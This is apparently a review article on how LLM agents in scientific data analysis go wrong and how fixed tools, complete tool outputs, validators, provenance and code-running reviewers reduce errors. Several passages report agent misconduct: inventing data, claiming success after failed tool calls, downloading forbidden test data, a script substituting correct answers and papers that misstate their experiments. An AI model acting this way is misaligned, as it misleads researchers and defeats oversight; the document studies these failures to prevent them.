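A model could still cause an error when using FORTHought's second documented tool, which is for electron-microscope images. The model reads the magnification from a label on the image and passes it to the tool. The software rejects the call if the model names this argument `magnification` instead of `mag_label`. But if the model misread x40000 as x4000, and the microscope had both settings, the call would be valid and every distance would come out about ten times too large.

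### How much the model may still decide

Systems that restrict the model must still leave it some choices, and they differ in how many. The system in *Assist, Don't Analyze* (Koonchanok, Kale and Reda, 2025) leaves very few. GPT-4 matches the user's request to a task on a fixed list and writes a formula such as `price ~ duration`, for predicting a flight's price from its duration. Tested packages in R, a statistical programming language, then do all the fitting and statistical testing. If no task matches, the system prompts the user to try a different query.

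The formula still matters because it determines what the regression controls for. In the paper's example, an analyst first leaves out travel class, then notices in a chart that economy and business tickets form separate clusters. Koonchanok and colleagues present only this example, without a user study or accuracy figures, so it is unknown how often GPT-4 writes the formula that a user meant.

In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) measured how well models translate requests. Their system answers questions about the 1000 Genomes data, a public collection of human genetic variation. The model only fills in a structured form with the relevant populations, chromosomes and regions. Ordinary code then turns the form into a workflow graph, which specifies the processing steps and their order. Identical forms give identical workflows when the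 data and computers are the same.

Without help, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in every field correctly on 44 percent of 150 test questions. That rose to 83 percent when it could consult documents listing, for example, the code for each population and the position of each gene region. GPT-5.4 rose from 39 to 80 percent. With the documents, both models were always right on questions that used exact codes or common names. On questions containing invalid terms, Claude got 57 percent right and GPT-5.4 got 60 percent.

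The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did worse with more guidance, scoring 71 percent with only the vocabulary documents but 62 percent with the full set. A wrong form produces the same wrong workflow every time, so rerunning it would not reveal the mistake, but the user can catch it when the system presents its plan for approval.

A model that combines several tools can also make mistakes that checking each call separately would miss. Strickland and colleagues describe an example in which an agent loads a dataset, trains a predictive model on some of its columns and uses that model to design a new material. Each call can be valid even if the chosen columns are not in the dataset, or if the trained model predicts a different property from the one the design step needs. They propose schema-gated orchestration, in which nothing runs until software has checked the complete plan, including what each step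 passes to the next.

The proposal draws on interviews with 18 experts from nine companies and one independent consultancy, in fields such as food, chemicals and semiconductors. The experts wanted repeatable, validated computation but also the freedom to try alternatives in conversation. One said about three-quarters of formulation work is recombining known components with small variations. All the interviewees came through the customer network of Intellegens, the software company that employs most of the researchers, so they may not be typical.

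Strickland and colleagues then had three language models rate 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 for determinism and for conversational flexibility. Only OpenAI's tool calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate averaged at least 3.5 on both. The models' ratings agreed closely, but the ratings describe how the systems work and do not measure the accuracy of any analysis. The researchers have not yet evaluated a working version of their own design, and they call doing so the most pressing next step.

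*ChatSpatial* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that leaves more decisions to the model. The system analyses spatial transcriptomics data, which record how active genes are at different places in a tissue. Its 20 tools contain more than 60 methods, and the model chooses both the method and its settings. The schemas include advice, such as how many neighbouring points to consider for each type of instrument, but the model can ignore it.

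Yang and colleagues gave eight requests to three small models, ten times each, at a temperature of 1. The models chose the same tool for a given request in all 240 trials, which is unsurprising because the team had written each request to match one tool. Settings with a fixed list of options, such as the statistical method, were consistent 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for free-text settings. So two runs can call the same tool but analyse the data with different methods.

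The models differed widely in consistency on the settings with fixed options. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 100 percent consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.8 percent and GPT-5 Mini 58.3 percent. Yang and colleagues call the overall figure of 75.7 percent cross-model consistency, but it is the average of these three, so it seems to measure how often each model agreed with itself, not whether the models agreed with one another.

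The team also asked the same models to write Python code for the eight tasks. On the six tasks that Python packages can handle, 42 percent of Gemini's scripts and 15 percent of Claude's had syntax errors, and GPT-5 Mini produced no code for five of the eight tasks. An agent that could read documentation and error messages would probably do much better. The comparison also counts scripts that could not run, so it provides little evidence about silent errors, which matter most.

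Yang and colleagues also tested ChatSpatial by repeating two published cancer studies, and reached the same main conclusions, partly with different methods. In repeating the oral cancer study, they found more macrophages, a type of immune cell, at the tumour's edge than in its core in 11 of 12 samples. The signal for T cells was weaker than in the original study, which they attribute to the change of methods. They also acknowledge that both studies may have been in the model's training data.

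Zou, You and colleagues (2026) present MATO in *Reliable Data Science Analysis with Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Tools Orchestration*. It gives the model a library of 223 functions, built largely with the help of a language model and then validated. The model can read a function's source code before calling it, so it can check details such as which version of a t-test the function runs. If no function is similar enough to the task, the model writes new code. It also writes the code that cleans the data, so no fixed tool handles the step where income codes cause trouble.

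On a corrected set of data-analysis questions, MATO was more accurate than two other agent systems, MetaGPT and InfiAgent, with all five models tested. With GPT-4.1 it scored 98.4 percent, against 95.3 for MetaGPT and 92.1 for InfiAgent. Its lead over MetaGPT ranged from 0.8 points with GPT-4o to about 9 points with Qwen-Max, the weakest model in the comparison. The test did not isolate the effect of the library, so part of the gain may come from a separate component that repairs errors. Zou and colleagues also did not report whether repeated runs agreed.

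An agent for collider physics leaves even more to the model. In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) divided a study of the Higgs boson into steps, which the program Snakemake ran in a fixed order, but the model wrote new code within each step. Over 219 trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 58 percent of the time at preparing the data, 88 percent at separating signal from background and 74 percent at sorting events into categories. The team tested the steps separately. If success at each step were independent of the others, all three would succeed in about 38 percent of attempts.

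In 41 of the 93 failures at data preparation, every event had a weight of zero, so none counted. In 23 of the 175 failures across all three steps, the model had made up data. A fixed order of steps cannot prevent this, because a file of made-up data can have the right name and format. The final outputs also varied between runs, even at temperature zero. Snakemake can repeat a saved analysis exactly, but the model wrote a new one each time.

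### What fixed tools cost

Writing a tool can be quick. Adamidis and colleagues report needing about an hour to write the code and at most three half-hour interviews, and the microscope tool took about a day from interview to working version. Most of the effort went into having the researcher run the tool on real data and find its mistakes. These figures come from developers who worked beside the users, and a tool for many laboratories would have to handle more file formats and opinions about the right method.

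Tools also need upkeep. ChatSpatial relies on outside packages whose functions can change, so its developers have to keep adapting the code that calls them. FORTHought also needs instructions for the model, because a model that gets an error may try another method and return a plausible but wrong result. Adamidis and colleagues warn that badly written instructions are worse than none, since they can lead the model to choose the wrong tool.

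No tool library covers every question. When a tool is missing, a system can refuse the request, as the R-based one does, or let the model write code, as MATO does. Refusing keeps the guarantee but leaves the user without an answer, while new code brings back the variation that the tools were meant to remove. Balis and colleagues would need new documents and a new workflow generator for every scientific field. Strickland and colleagues expect the gaps to be worst in frontier research, where scientists most need flexibility. Fixed tools also offer little to researchers who have not yet settled on a procedure.

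A fixed tool repeats its developer's mistakes in every run. The early version of the photoluminescence tool, which used the wrong curve and the wrong measure of intensity, would also have given the same result in all four runs, with a standard deviation of zero, just like the corrected version. The only way to find those mistakes was to ask the student. Once someone finds a mistake, however, a fixed tool is easier to correct than a collection of generated scripts. The developer changes it in one place, and if each result includes the tool's version, users can see which earlier analyses they need to repeat.

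Tools also make it easy to try many specifications, because the user only has to change one argument. That could encourage p-hacking. But a log of every call would provide the accurate count of tests needed to correct for multiple testing, as long as the agent cannot run analyses outside the tools.

A fixed method can also hide a disagreement that users should know about. If all of Gao and Xiao's agents had called a tool that measured trading volume in dollars, they would all have reported growth, and users would not have seen that volume fell when measured in shares. A developer can avoid this by making the measure a required argument or by having the tool return both results.

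## How a tool call can succeed and still mislead

A fixed tool can also mislead an agent by omitting information from its output. Many scientific tools fetch records from a public database, and several programs by different developers handle those records before the model receives them.

### From the database to the report

Suppose a user asks what share of a gene's known variants cause disease, and the database holds 10,000 records on that gene (the numbers are invented). The agent calls a wrapper, a small program that presents the database to the agent as a tool. The wrapper sends a request to the database's application programming interface (API), through which other programs read its data. Each link in this chain can lose something:

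1. The database may lack a distinction that matters, for example because it files two forms of a protein under one name.
2. The API returns the first 1,000 records, the total of 10,000 and a code for requesting the next page.
3. The wrapper passes on the 1,000 records but leaves out the total and the code.
4. The agent does its calculation on 1,000 records and describes them in its report as "the records".

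The first 1,000 records an API returns are rarely a random sample. If the API lists the best-studied variants first, 300 of the first 1,000 might cause disease but only 700 of the other 9,000. An agent that used only the first 1,000 would report 30 percent when the true share is 10 percent.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give the example of a list silently cut off at 1,000 of 10,000 records. In the last step, which they call "silent amplification", the agent uses the incomplete list to make a claim about the whole database.

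The software that runs the agent can lose data too. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined an agent that looks for the causes of computer faults. Its software cut off long tool results after a fixed number of characters, which damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results. Because the end of each long result was lost, one field in the cut results reached the model in 4.7 percent of calls and another in 99.3 percent. The longest prompt filled less than 6 percent of the model's limit, so there was room for the missing text.

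In a controlled test where tool results were cut in the same way, the agent still found the cause in all 15 runs because it could work out the answer from other data, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. On a larger recording, where it could not get the answer from other data, it failed in all five runs with cut results and succeeded in three of six with complete results. These runs are too few to establish how much the cuts reduce accuracy.

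### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues looked for silent failures in ToolUniverse, an open platform that gives agents access to scientific databases and software. They sampled 63 of these resources. For each one, a coding agent read the manuals, API documentation, release notes and bug reports, and listed candidate failures, such as places where the API or wrapper seemed to offer less than the website.

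The team turned each candidate into a query with real identifiers. An agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, answered the queries through ToolUniverse. The team did not ask this agent to check whether the output was complete. If the first query showed the suspected failure, the team ran four more. Otherwise, it ran two more. The coding agent judged the results.

Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 databases by hand, repeating calls to the APIs and the agent. They confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in the API, 25 in the wrapper, and 11 in the database or the agent's interpretation. The researchers could not determine where the other three arose. The table gives an example for each of the seven places where they looked for failures.

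| Place of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The database has a limitation | ChIP-Atlas files the protein phospho-SMAD3 under SMAD3 |
| The API lacks a function | The ChIP-Atlas website can test for differences between samples, but its API cannot |
| The API omits some data | AMPSphere's website predicts whether a peptide kills microbes, but its API leaves this out |
| The wrapper lacks a function | AMPSphere's API gives totals for the database, but no wrapper fetches them |
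| The wrapper omits some data | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbial genomes, drops the scores for genome quality |
| The agent cannot use the output | No confirmed case |
| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a significance score from ChIP-Atlas for a raw count |

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences. Problems with searching, filtering or ranking came second, with 20.

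In the SMAD3 case, a missing label can change a biological conclusion. SMAD3 is a protein that helps carry signals into the cell nucleus, and phospho-SMAD3 is the same protein activated by attached phosphate groups. ChIP-Atlas collects experiments on where proteins bind to DNA. A researcher who searches it for the active form's binding sites may get experiments on either form, with no label to tell them apart.

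The misread score equals −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is a p-value corrected for multiple testing. A score of 20 means q is 0.01, and the score of 500 that the agent took for a count means q is 10⁻⁵⁰. An agent that does not know the formula might also think a score of 40 is twice as strong as a score of 20, although q is 100 times smaller.

The 1,000-record example has a real counterpart in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, whose search tool returns at most 1,000 entries although the database holds more than 61,000. Singh and colleagues class this as a wrapper failure but elsewhere attribute the cap to the API. For KEGG, a database of biological pathways, they also count a missing function as a wrapper failure, although the API does not offer that function. The split between 52 and 25 is therefore approximate.

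### Why 91 failures do not give a failure rate

The 91 failures make up 46 percent of the 198 test cases. The rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, because the team created each test case only after something in the documents suggested a failure. The paper also describes the choice of the 15 databases both as random and as based on documented candidate failures, so how the team chose them is unclear.

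The small model is another reason for caution. A stronger model might have known the score formula or noticed that exactly 1,000 results is suspicious. But it could not have recovered a field that the wrapper drops without querying the API directly.

Singh and colleagues also do not report how many of the 91 failures led the agent to say something false. They observe only that the agent generally disclosed visible errors, such as a failed authorisation, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

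For *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 418 tools that look up records, taken from MCP servers, agent toolkits and benchmarks. Among the server and toolkit tools that cap their results, about two in five gave no count, flag or other sign that more records existed. Most of these wrapped an API that provides such a sign. For example, the payment company Stripe's API returns a `has_more` flag, but one tool for listing customers drops it. A language model classified the tools, and a researcher who checked 20 of them agreed with it on 18. The June 2025 version of MCP had no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial, so developers had to add their own.

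### Descriptions that do not match the tool

An agent normally chooses a tool from its description without seeing the code, so it can also go wrong before the call. A schema check would not catch a description that gives a parameter the wrong meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 (32 percent) had this error and 3,093 (29 percent) did not describe what a tool returns.

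Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93 percent of cases. This is lower than the figures from Wang and colleagues, partly because one server can offer many tools. Overclaiming was especially common. For instance, a tool might be described as searching local and cloud files when its code searches only local ones. The agent may then report that a file stored in the cloud does not exist.

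Descriptions also affect which tool a model picks. Wang and colleagues found that when several servers did the same job, a model chose one with a well-written description 72 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent. This preference helps only if the description is true. Shi and colleagues show that inaccurate descriptions can lead models to favour the wrong tool.

### Whether agents notice

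*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use what a tool returns. It contains 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. In 750 tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model has probably memorized. The other 250 need no tool. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3 percent of the 750 tasks. It skipped the tool in 11.8 percent and ignored the result in 1.7 percent. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, ignored the result in 30.4 percent of the 750 tasks and called a tool in 98.4 percent of the tasks that needed none.

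A model can score high on this benchmark and still report incomplete results, because the benchmark rewards using a tool's output over the model's own memory. If a model's memory indicates that a database has 61,000 entries but the tool returns only 1,000, reporting the 1,000 would meet the benchmark's requirement.

Agents are much better at noticing explicit errors than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool worked normally, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms.

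An instruction to check each result made no difference. Kraishan notes that a short warning did help in an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), which used a faulty calculator. A model can check a sum by estimating it, but every record in a truncated list may be correct, so the model has much less to check.

### What a tool would have to return

In the gene example, the tool could prevent most of these misunderstandings by returning more than the records:

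- **Total count.** The output would give the number of matches (10,000) and the number returned (1,000).
- **Truncation flag.** The output would mark the list as incomplete and explain how to get the rest.
- **Units.** Each value would have a unit, and each score a formula. In the audit, Expression Atlas returned gene-activity values without stating which of two common scales they used.
- **Evidence grade.** The output would separate a single laboratory's finding from a conclusion based on several sources. The audit found that this difference could disappear in data from CIViC, a database of cancer variants.
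- **Data version.** The output would identify the release of the database, so that a later user could tell whether a different answer came from new data.

Researchers have tested the first two. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an agent that searches a historical archive in New York. For 1920, one of its tools returned 20 documents under the heading "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave three models the same results in two wordings, one that left out such limits and one that stated them. The table shows how many answers contained an unsupported claim; each figure is based on 120 answers.

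| Information at issue | Left out | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| How much of a text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| Whether a page number is an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belongs to | 100% | 94% |

The last row concerns an archive that numbers its documents and page scans separately. When the user wanted a scan number and the output contained only a document number, the models usually gave the document number, even when it was labeled. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce this distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where a tool needs a scan number.

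The fuller wording also contained instructions, such as an instruction not to tell the user that a term is absent, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the added facts. The cases came from known faults in one system, and the models could not make further calls.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of including the total number of matches in a tool's output, without adding instructions. In a typical task, an agent had to cancel a customer's flight, but the search returned only one of two matching reservations. When the output didn't indicate that a second match existed, three recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs. When it included a total of two, they always looked up the other record and never acted. Even with the total shown, a group of 36 earlier models acted in 54 percent of runs.

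A general note that other records might match was less useful than a count, because it made the recent models hold back in most runs even when only one record existed. Stating the limit only in the tool's description worked worse, and the recent models still acted on the first of two records in 38 to 81 percent of runs. These results may not carry over fully to data analysis, because looking up one more reservation is easier than fetching 9,000 more records.

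Advice on what to do next may also help. *TurnCost* (2026) reports that coding agents narrowed their search 76.9 percent of the time after a truncation notice with advice, compared with 44.0 percent after a truncation marker without advice. Only 50 results had the marker without advice, and the comparison was not a controlled experiment. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports controlled tests in which warnings about suspect results helped agents complete tasks only when the warnings listed other tools to try.

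The agent must then pass the limitation on to the user. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed. The models claimed success without evidence in 22.8 percent of responses, but in 0.8 percent when they had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action. The test did not include partly successful calls, such as one that returns 1,000 of 10,000 records.

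None of these experiments tests units, evidence grades or data versions, although Jeffries's label for estimated page numbers resembles an evidence grade. *Mozi* (2026) describes a drug-discovery agent whose search tools return the source database and version, but a description of the design cannot show how many errors it prevents. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) lists recording data versions in scientific workflows as an open problem. Unit labels may also be less effective than they seem, since a model that ignores the label on a document number could ignore the unit beside a measurement.

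## Automatic checks before a result is accepted

Better tool output helps an agent avoid mistakes, but the agent can still ignore it. A system can therefore also check each result before anyone uses it. The simplest check is a validator, which is code that compares a result with a stated requirement. For example, it might check that every BMI lies between 10 and 100, or that merging two tables adds no rows. No set of validators covers every error, so a result that passes can still be wrong, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

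### When to release a result

A system can make two mistakes here. It can release an invalid result or withhold a valid one. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, weigh the costs of the two against each other. Let p be the probability that a result is invalid, I the cost of releasing an invalid result and W the cost of withholding a valid one. Releasing has an expected cost of pI, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Releasing is therefore cheaper when pI < (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

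p < W / (I + W).

If I is 9 and W is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent. If 100 results each have an 8 percent chance of being invalid, the expected total loss is 8 × 9 = 72 from releasing them all and 92 × 1 = 92 from withholding them all. At 12 percent, the expected loss is 108 from releasing them and 88 from withholding them.

Acharya and colleagues apply a penalty of W whenever the user does not get a valid result, which leads to the same threshold. They set I at five times W, so their system releases a result only if its estimated risk is below one in six. The right ratio of I to W depends on the use. A chart for an internal meeting might justify setting I equal to W, which gives a threshold of 50 percent, while a treatment recommendation might need a threshold of 1 percent or less.

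A third option is to run another validator. Suppose 20 of 100 results are invalid, which is too many to release under the 10 percent threshold. A hypothetical validator finds 90 percent of invalid results and never flags a valid one. It flags 18 results and passes 82, two of which are invalid, so a result that passes has a 2.4 percent chance of being invalid. Withholding all 100 results would mean a loss of 80, one for each valid result. Releasing the 82 means a loss of 18, nine for each invalid result. The validator is therefore worth running if the expense of 100 runs is less than 62 in the same units.

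Nobody knows p for a new analysis. Acharya and colleagues could estimate p in theirs because they had planted the errors themselves.

### An experiment with planted errors

Their system is a harness, software that surrounds an analysis and controls which of its outputs people may use. They tested it on two small workflows. One summarised a published table on the accuracy of software for finding genetic variants, and the other simulated epidemics. Each workflow began with a shared step, then split into two branches that each produced a result. They used a separate answer key, which the harness could not access, to determine whether each result was valid.

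The 60 test instances, which the team had kept apart from those used to develop the system, contained 120 results. Some instances had no fault or only a harmless change, such as different units. Others had an error in one branch, an error in the shared step, an outdated input, or a warning that arrived late. The team ran every instance under several policies:

| Policy | Valid results delivered (of 120) | Invalid results released | Added validator runs | Cost per instance |
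|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | – | 13.00 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | – | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with repairs | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk estimate from the result's own checks | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
| Risk estimate that includes earlier steps | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Validate every candidate | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Validate at random | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

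The first two policies ran every available check but repaired nothing. The fixed rules allowed repairs and required extra validators when a check came close to failing. No check came close, so the extra validators never ran and this policy released 37 invalid results. Validating every candidate prevented all invalid releases.

The better of the two risk models was just as safe with 31 percent fewer validator runs, but it delivered 12 fewer valid results. It is unclear whether it chose well where to validate, because placing about the same number of validators at random delivered one more valid result and let through three invalid ones, a difference too small to rule out chance. The other risk model, which ignored earlier steps, was so cautious that on the published table it delivered only 2 of 60 valid results and withheld all 20 that had no fault.

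Language models did not measurably change safety or yield, except that one lowered the yield. Three open models could pick repairs from a fixed menu and review each release, but they could not override the harness. With the better risk estimate, adding Gemma 3 cut the number of valid results from 100 to 84, while Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.2 changed nothing. The review role did not really test the models, because the harness called a model only when no known problem remained, and the prompt instructed it to approve in that situation. The models approved all 846 candidates, including 44 invalid ones for each model.

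### Containment and recomputation

Suppose one cleaning step prepares a survey for two analyses, one of income and one of BMI. If a check finds a fault in the BMI regression, the income result may still be sound. Containment blocks only the faulty step and everything that uses its output. In the experiment, this delivered 64 valid results, compared with 48 when the whole workflow stopped.

If the fault is in the cleaning step, both results are suspect. The harness keeps every version of every output and records which earlier versions went into each one, so it can find everything that depends on the faulty step, correct that step and recompute the later ones. A repair always creates a new version, so an old result cannot replace a corrected one unnoticed. If the fault becomes known only after release, the harness retracts the affected results.

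The retractions were too broad because a late warning applied to every version of a step, including those the harness had already repaired. Even the policy that validated everything lost seven valid results this way. Attaching each warning to a particular version would avoid this.

*ControlA* (Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a conceptual framework combining early detection, containment and recovery for scientific agents. Acharya and colleagues estimated experimentally how much each part contributes, though only under artificial conditions.

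### The limits of planted faults

The same team designed the faults and the validators, and during development the validators never raised a false alarm. Real errors can take forms that nobody wrote a validator for, and real validators sometimes flag sound results. The planted faults affected 55 of the 120 results, a share chosen for the test, so the estimated risks do not apply to ordinary research. After seeing the first results, the team added two policies to the comparison, validating everything and validating at random.

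Finding no errors also does not mean that the true error rate is zero. The better risk model released 106 results, all valid. Even if these were 106 independent cases, that record would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. They were not independent, because the instances came from only 16 groups of related cases.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

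Validators check requirements written in advance. Another approach checks whether an analysis matches its own description. In *AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one language model, the analyst, wrote a workflow (a plan of the steps in words) and the code to carry it out. A second model, the inspector, wrote its own program from the workflow and the location of the data, without seeing the analyst's code. The analysis counted as reproducible if both programs gave the same result. A person could then judge the method from the workflow without reading the code line by line.

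Two properties make this possible. *Sufficiency* means that the workflow contains everything needed to reproduce the result. *Completeness* means that it contains nothing irrelevant that could lead the inspector astray. The second term is easy to misread, since in everyday English "complete" is closer to what Zeng and colleagues call sufficient. They express both properties in one condition,

f_A(C | D, W) = f_I(C | W),

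where D is the task, W the workflow and C the code. The left side is the distribution of code that the analyst would write from the task and the workflow, and the right side is the distribution that the inspector would write from the workflow alone.

In the ten-person savings example, suppose the analyst's code removes the −1 that stands for the refusal and finds a difference of 3.5 BMI points, but the workflow lists only a comparison of two averages. An inspector that follows the workflow literally gets −2.2, so the workflow is not sufficient. If the workflow includes an age adjustment that the code never makes, it is not complete, and the inspector may get a third answer.

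Zeng and colleagues paired each of five analyst models with each of three inspector models, using 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks. GPT-4o inspected all the tasks. The other two inspectors covered only the 393 tasks from one benchmark, where their scores correlated strongly with GPT-4o's.

Reproducible analyses were correct 64.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 53.5 percent for irreproducible ones whose code ran. Easy tasks are probably both easier to describe and easier to solve, so this difference does not necessarily mean that a clear description improves an analysis.

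The researchers also tried two ways of prompting the analyst. Reproducibility-of-Thought adds an instruction that a person must be able to repeat the analysis from the workflow alone, and that the code must reflect every step. Reproducibility-Reflexion sends a failed analysis back for revision. On the 239 DiscoveryBench tasks, the share of GPT-4o's analyses that were reproducible rose from 42.7 percent with an ordinary step-by-step prompt to 48.5 percent with the instruction and 58.6 percent with revision. For o3-mini the figures were 55.2, 60.3 and 71.6 percent. Some of the gain from revision comes from giving failed workflows another attempt at the same kind of test.

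Accuracy improved less. On another benchmark, QRData, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 48.9 percent to 50.9 percent with the instruction and to 51.2 percent with revision. Across models and benchmarks, revision raised accuracy on the analyses that the models redid by an average of 4.15 percentage points.

About half of the irreproducible workflows left out a necessary step or detail. Another third described a step differently from the code, for example by naming the wrong statistical method, and the rest included steps that the code did not perform. Working in an agent loop sometimes lowered reproducibility. Llama 3.3's reproducibility on DiscoveryBench fell from 23.9 to 13.0 percent, apparently because its final workflow referred to earlier steps without repeating them.

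Two human analysts spent a total of about 240 hours on the DiscoveryBench tasks, and their accuracy and reproducibility were both 66.5 percent. With revision, o3-mini was more reproducible than the analysts, but no model got more than 35.6 percent of the tasks right. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably do better on both measures.

### Records that a rerun needs

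An inspector's fresh attempt tests the description of an analysis. Repeating the original run requires a record of what happened, which researchers call provenance. Six kinds of record matter most for an agent's analysis:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Code | Every script as it ran, in order, including failed versions |
| Data version | The release or a digital fingerprint of each file, plus the fields read and corrections applied |
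| Prompts | The general instructions, the question and every later message |
| Model version | The dated version and settings such as temperature |
| Environment | Package versions, random seeds, operating system and processor |
| Tool log | Each call with its arguments, full output and any error |

The code, data and environment are enough to rerun a saved script. The environment is easy to neglect, but *FAST-HEP* (2026), which describes software for particle physics, notes that the same work can give slightly different results with different software builds, numerical libraries or processors. *TRACEs* (2026) describes a system that stores each data file's history inside the file, even for intermediate files, so the history is kept when someone moves the file to another computer.

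Rerunning the agent also requires the prompts and model version, and even then its output may differ. With a complete log, researchers can replay the model's recorded answers instead of requesting new ones. Acharya and colleagues replayed all 540 runs that involved language models and got exactly the same outputs. When they sent 16 prompts to the models six times each, the wording varied but the decisions stayed the same.

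A record also helps in finding errors if it is structured so that the evidence is easy to find. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research agent in *DiscoveryAgent* that saves the question, findings and code in a checkpoint after every query. They took 50 claims from one of its projects, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked another agent to find the false ones. They scored this auditor by F1, which combines the share of false claims it flagged with the share of flagged claims that were false, and is 1 for a perfect auditor. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the final report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the false ones.

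The same model did worse on the records of two other agents. In one case, the report gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7 percent instead of the true 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary referred to another file for the true value instead of stating it.

Checkpoints also let researchers recover from a fault. During a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an auditor found that the agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions to avoid it. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before the round in which this happened, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

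*Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a harness that combines several of these measures. It runs scientific software in containers, which fix the version of every component, and it logs each action. It rents enough computing power to run simulations at the detail a study requires, so the agent has less reason to substitute a cruder one. A separate model, which has not seen the first model's conversation, then checks the work. The harness is meant to keep agents from reading documentation but not using it in their code, inventing data when a source returns an error, and simplifying a method without saying so. The researchers tried it on three case studies, in photonics, fluid dynamics and genetics, which is too few to tell how often it prevents these faults.

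### Reviewers with and without the code

AI reviewers that see only a manuscript can judge whether it is coherent, but not whether the experiments happened as described. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers. A reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs gave them 4.60. The two kinds of review used different systems, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. But the researchers also compared the papers with their files and found mismatches in 31 percent of Claude Code's papers, 5 percent of Codex's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's.

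Running the code is a stronger test than reading it. The largest experiment on this involved 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories over 12 weeks in 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv led it, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory founded a journal whose editor, authors and referees were all agents.

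The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections disclosed the limitation. According to the editor, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Their objections were almost useless for deciding which version to accept.

An agent serving as guest editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones, which were therefore more serious than the referees had thought. It was impossible to know which major criticisms were decisive before running the scripts.

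Just reading the code also helped. When the referees stopped during an outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer significant.

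Times Higher Education reports the study's finding that the agents' work was more rigorous than recent human preprints. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the assessment came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and this kind of review performed very poorly in the journal. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

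Running code did not solve problems of interpretation. Agents that recomputed main findings from saved files confirmed every claim they tested, yet 68 percent of 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. A script can confirm a p-value of 0.30 without showing that the study was too small to detect the effect.

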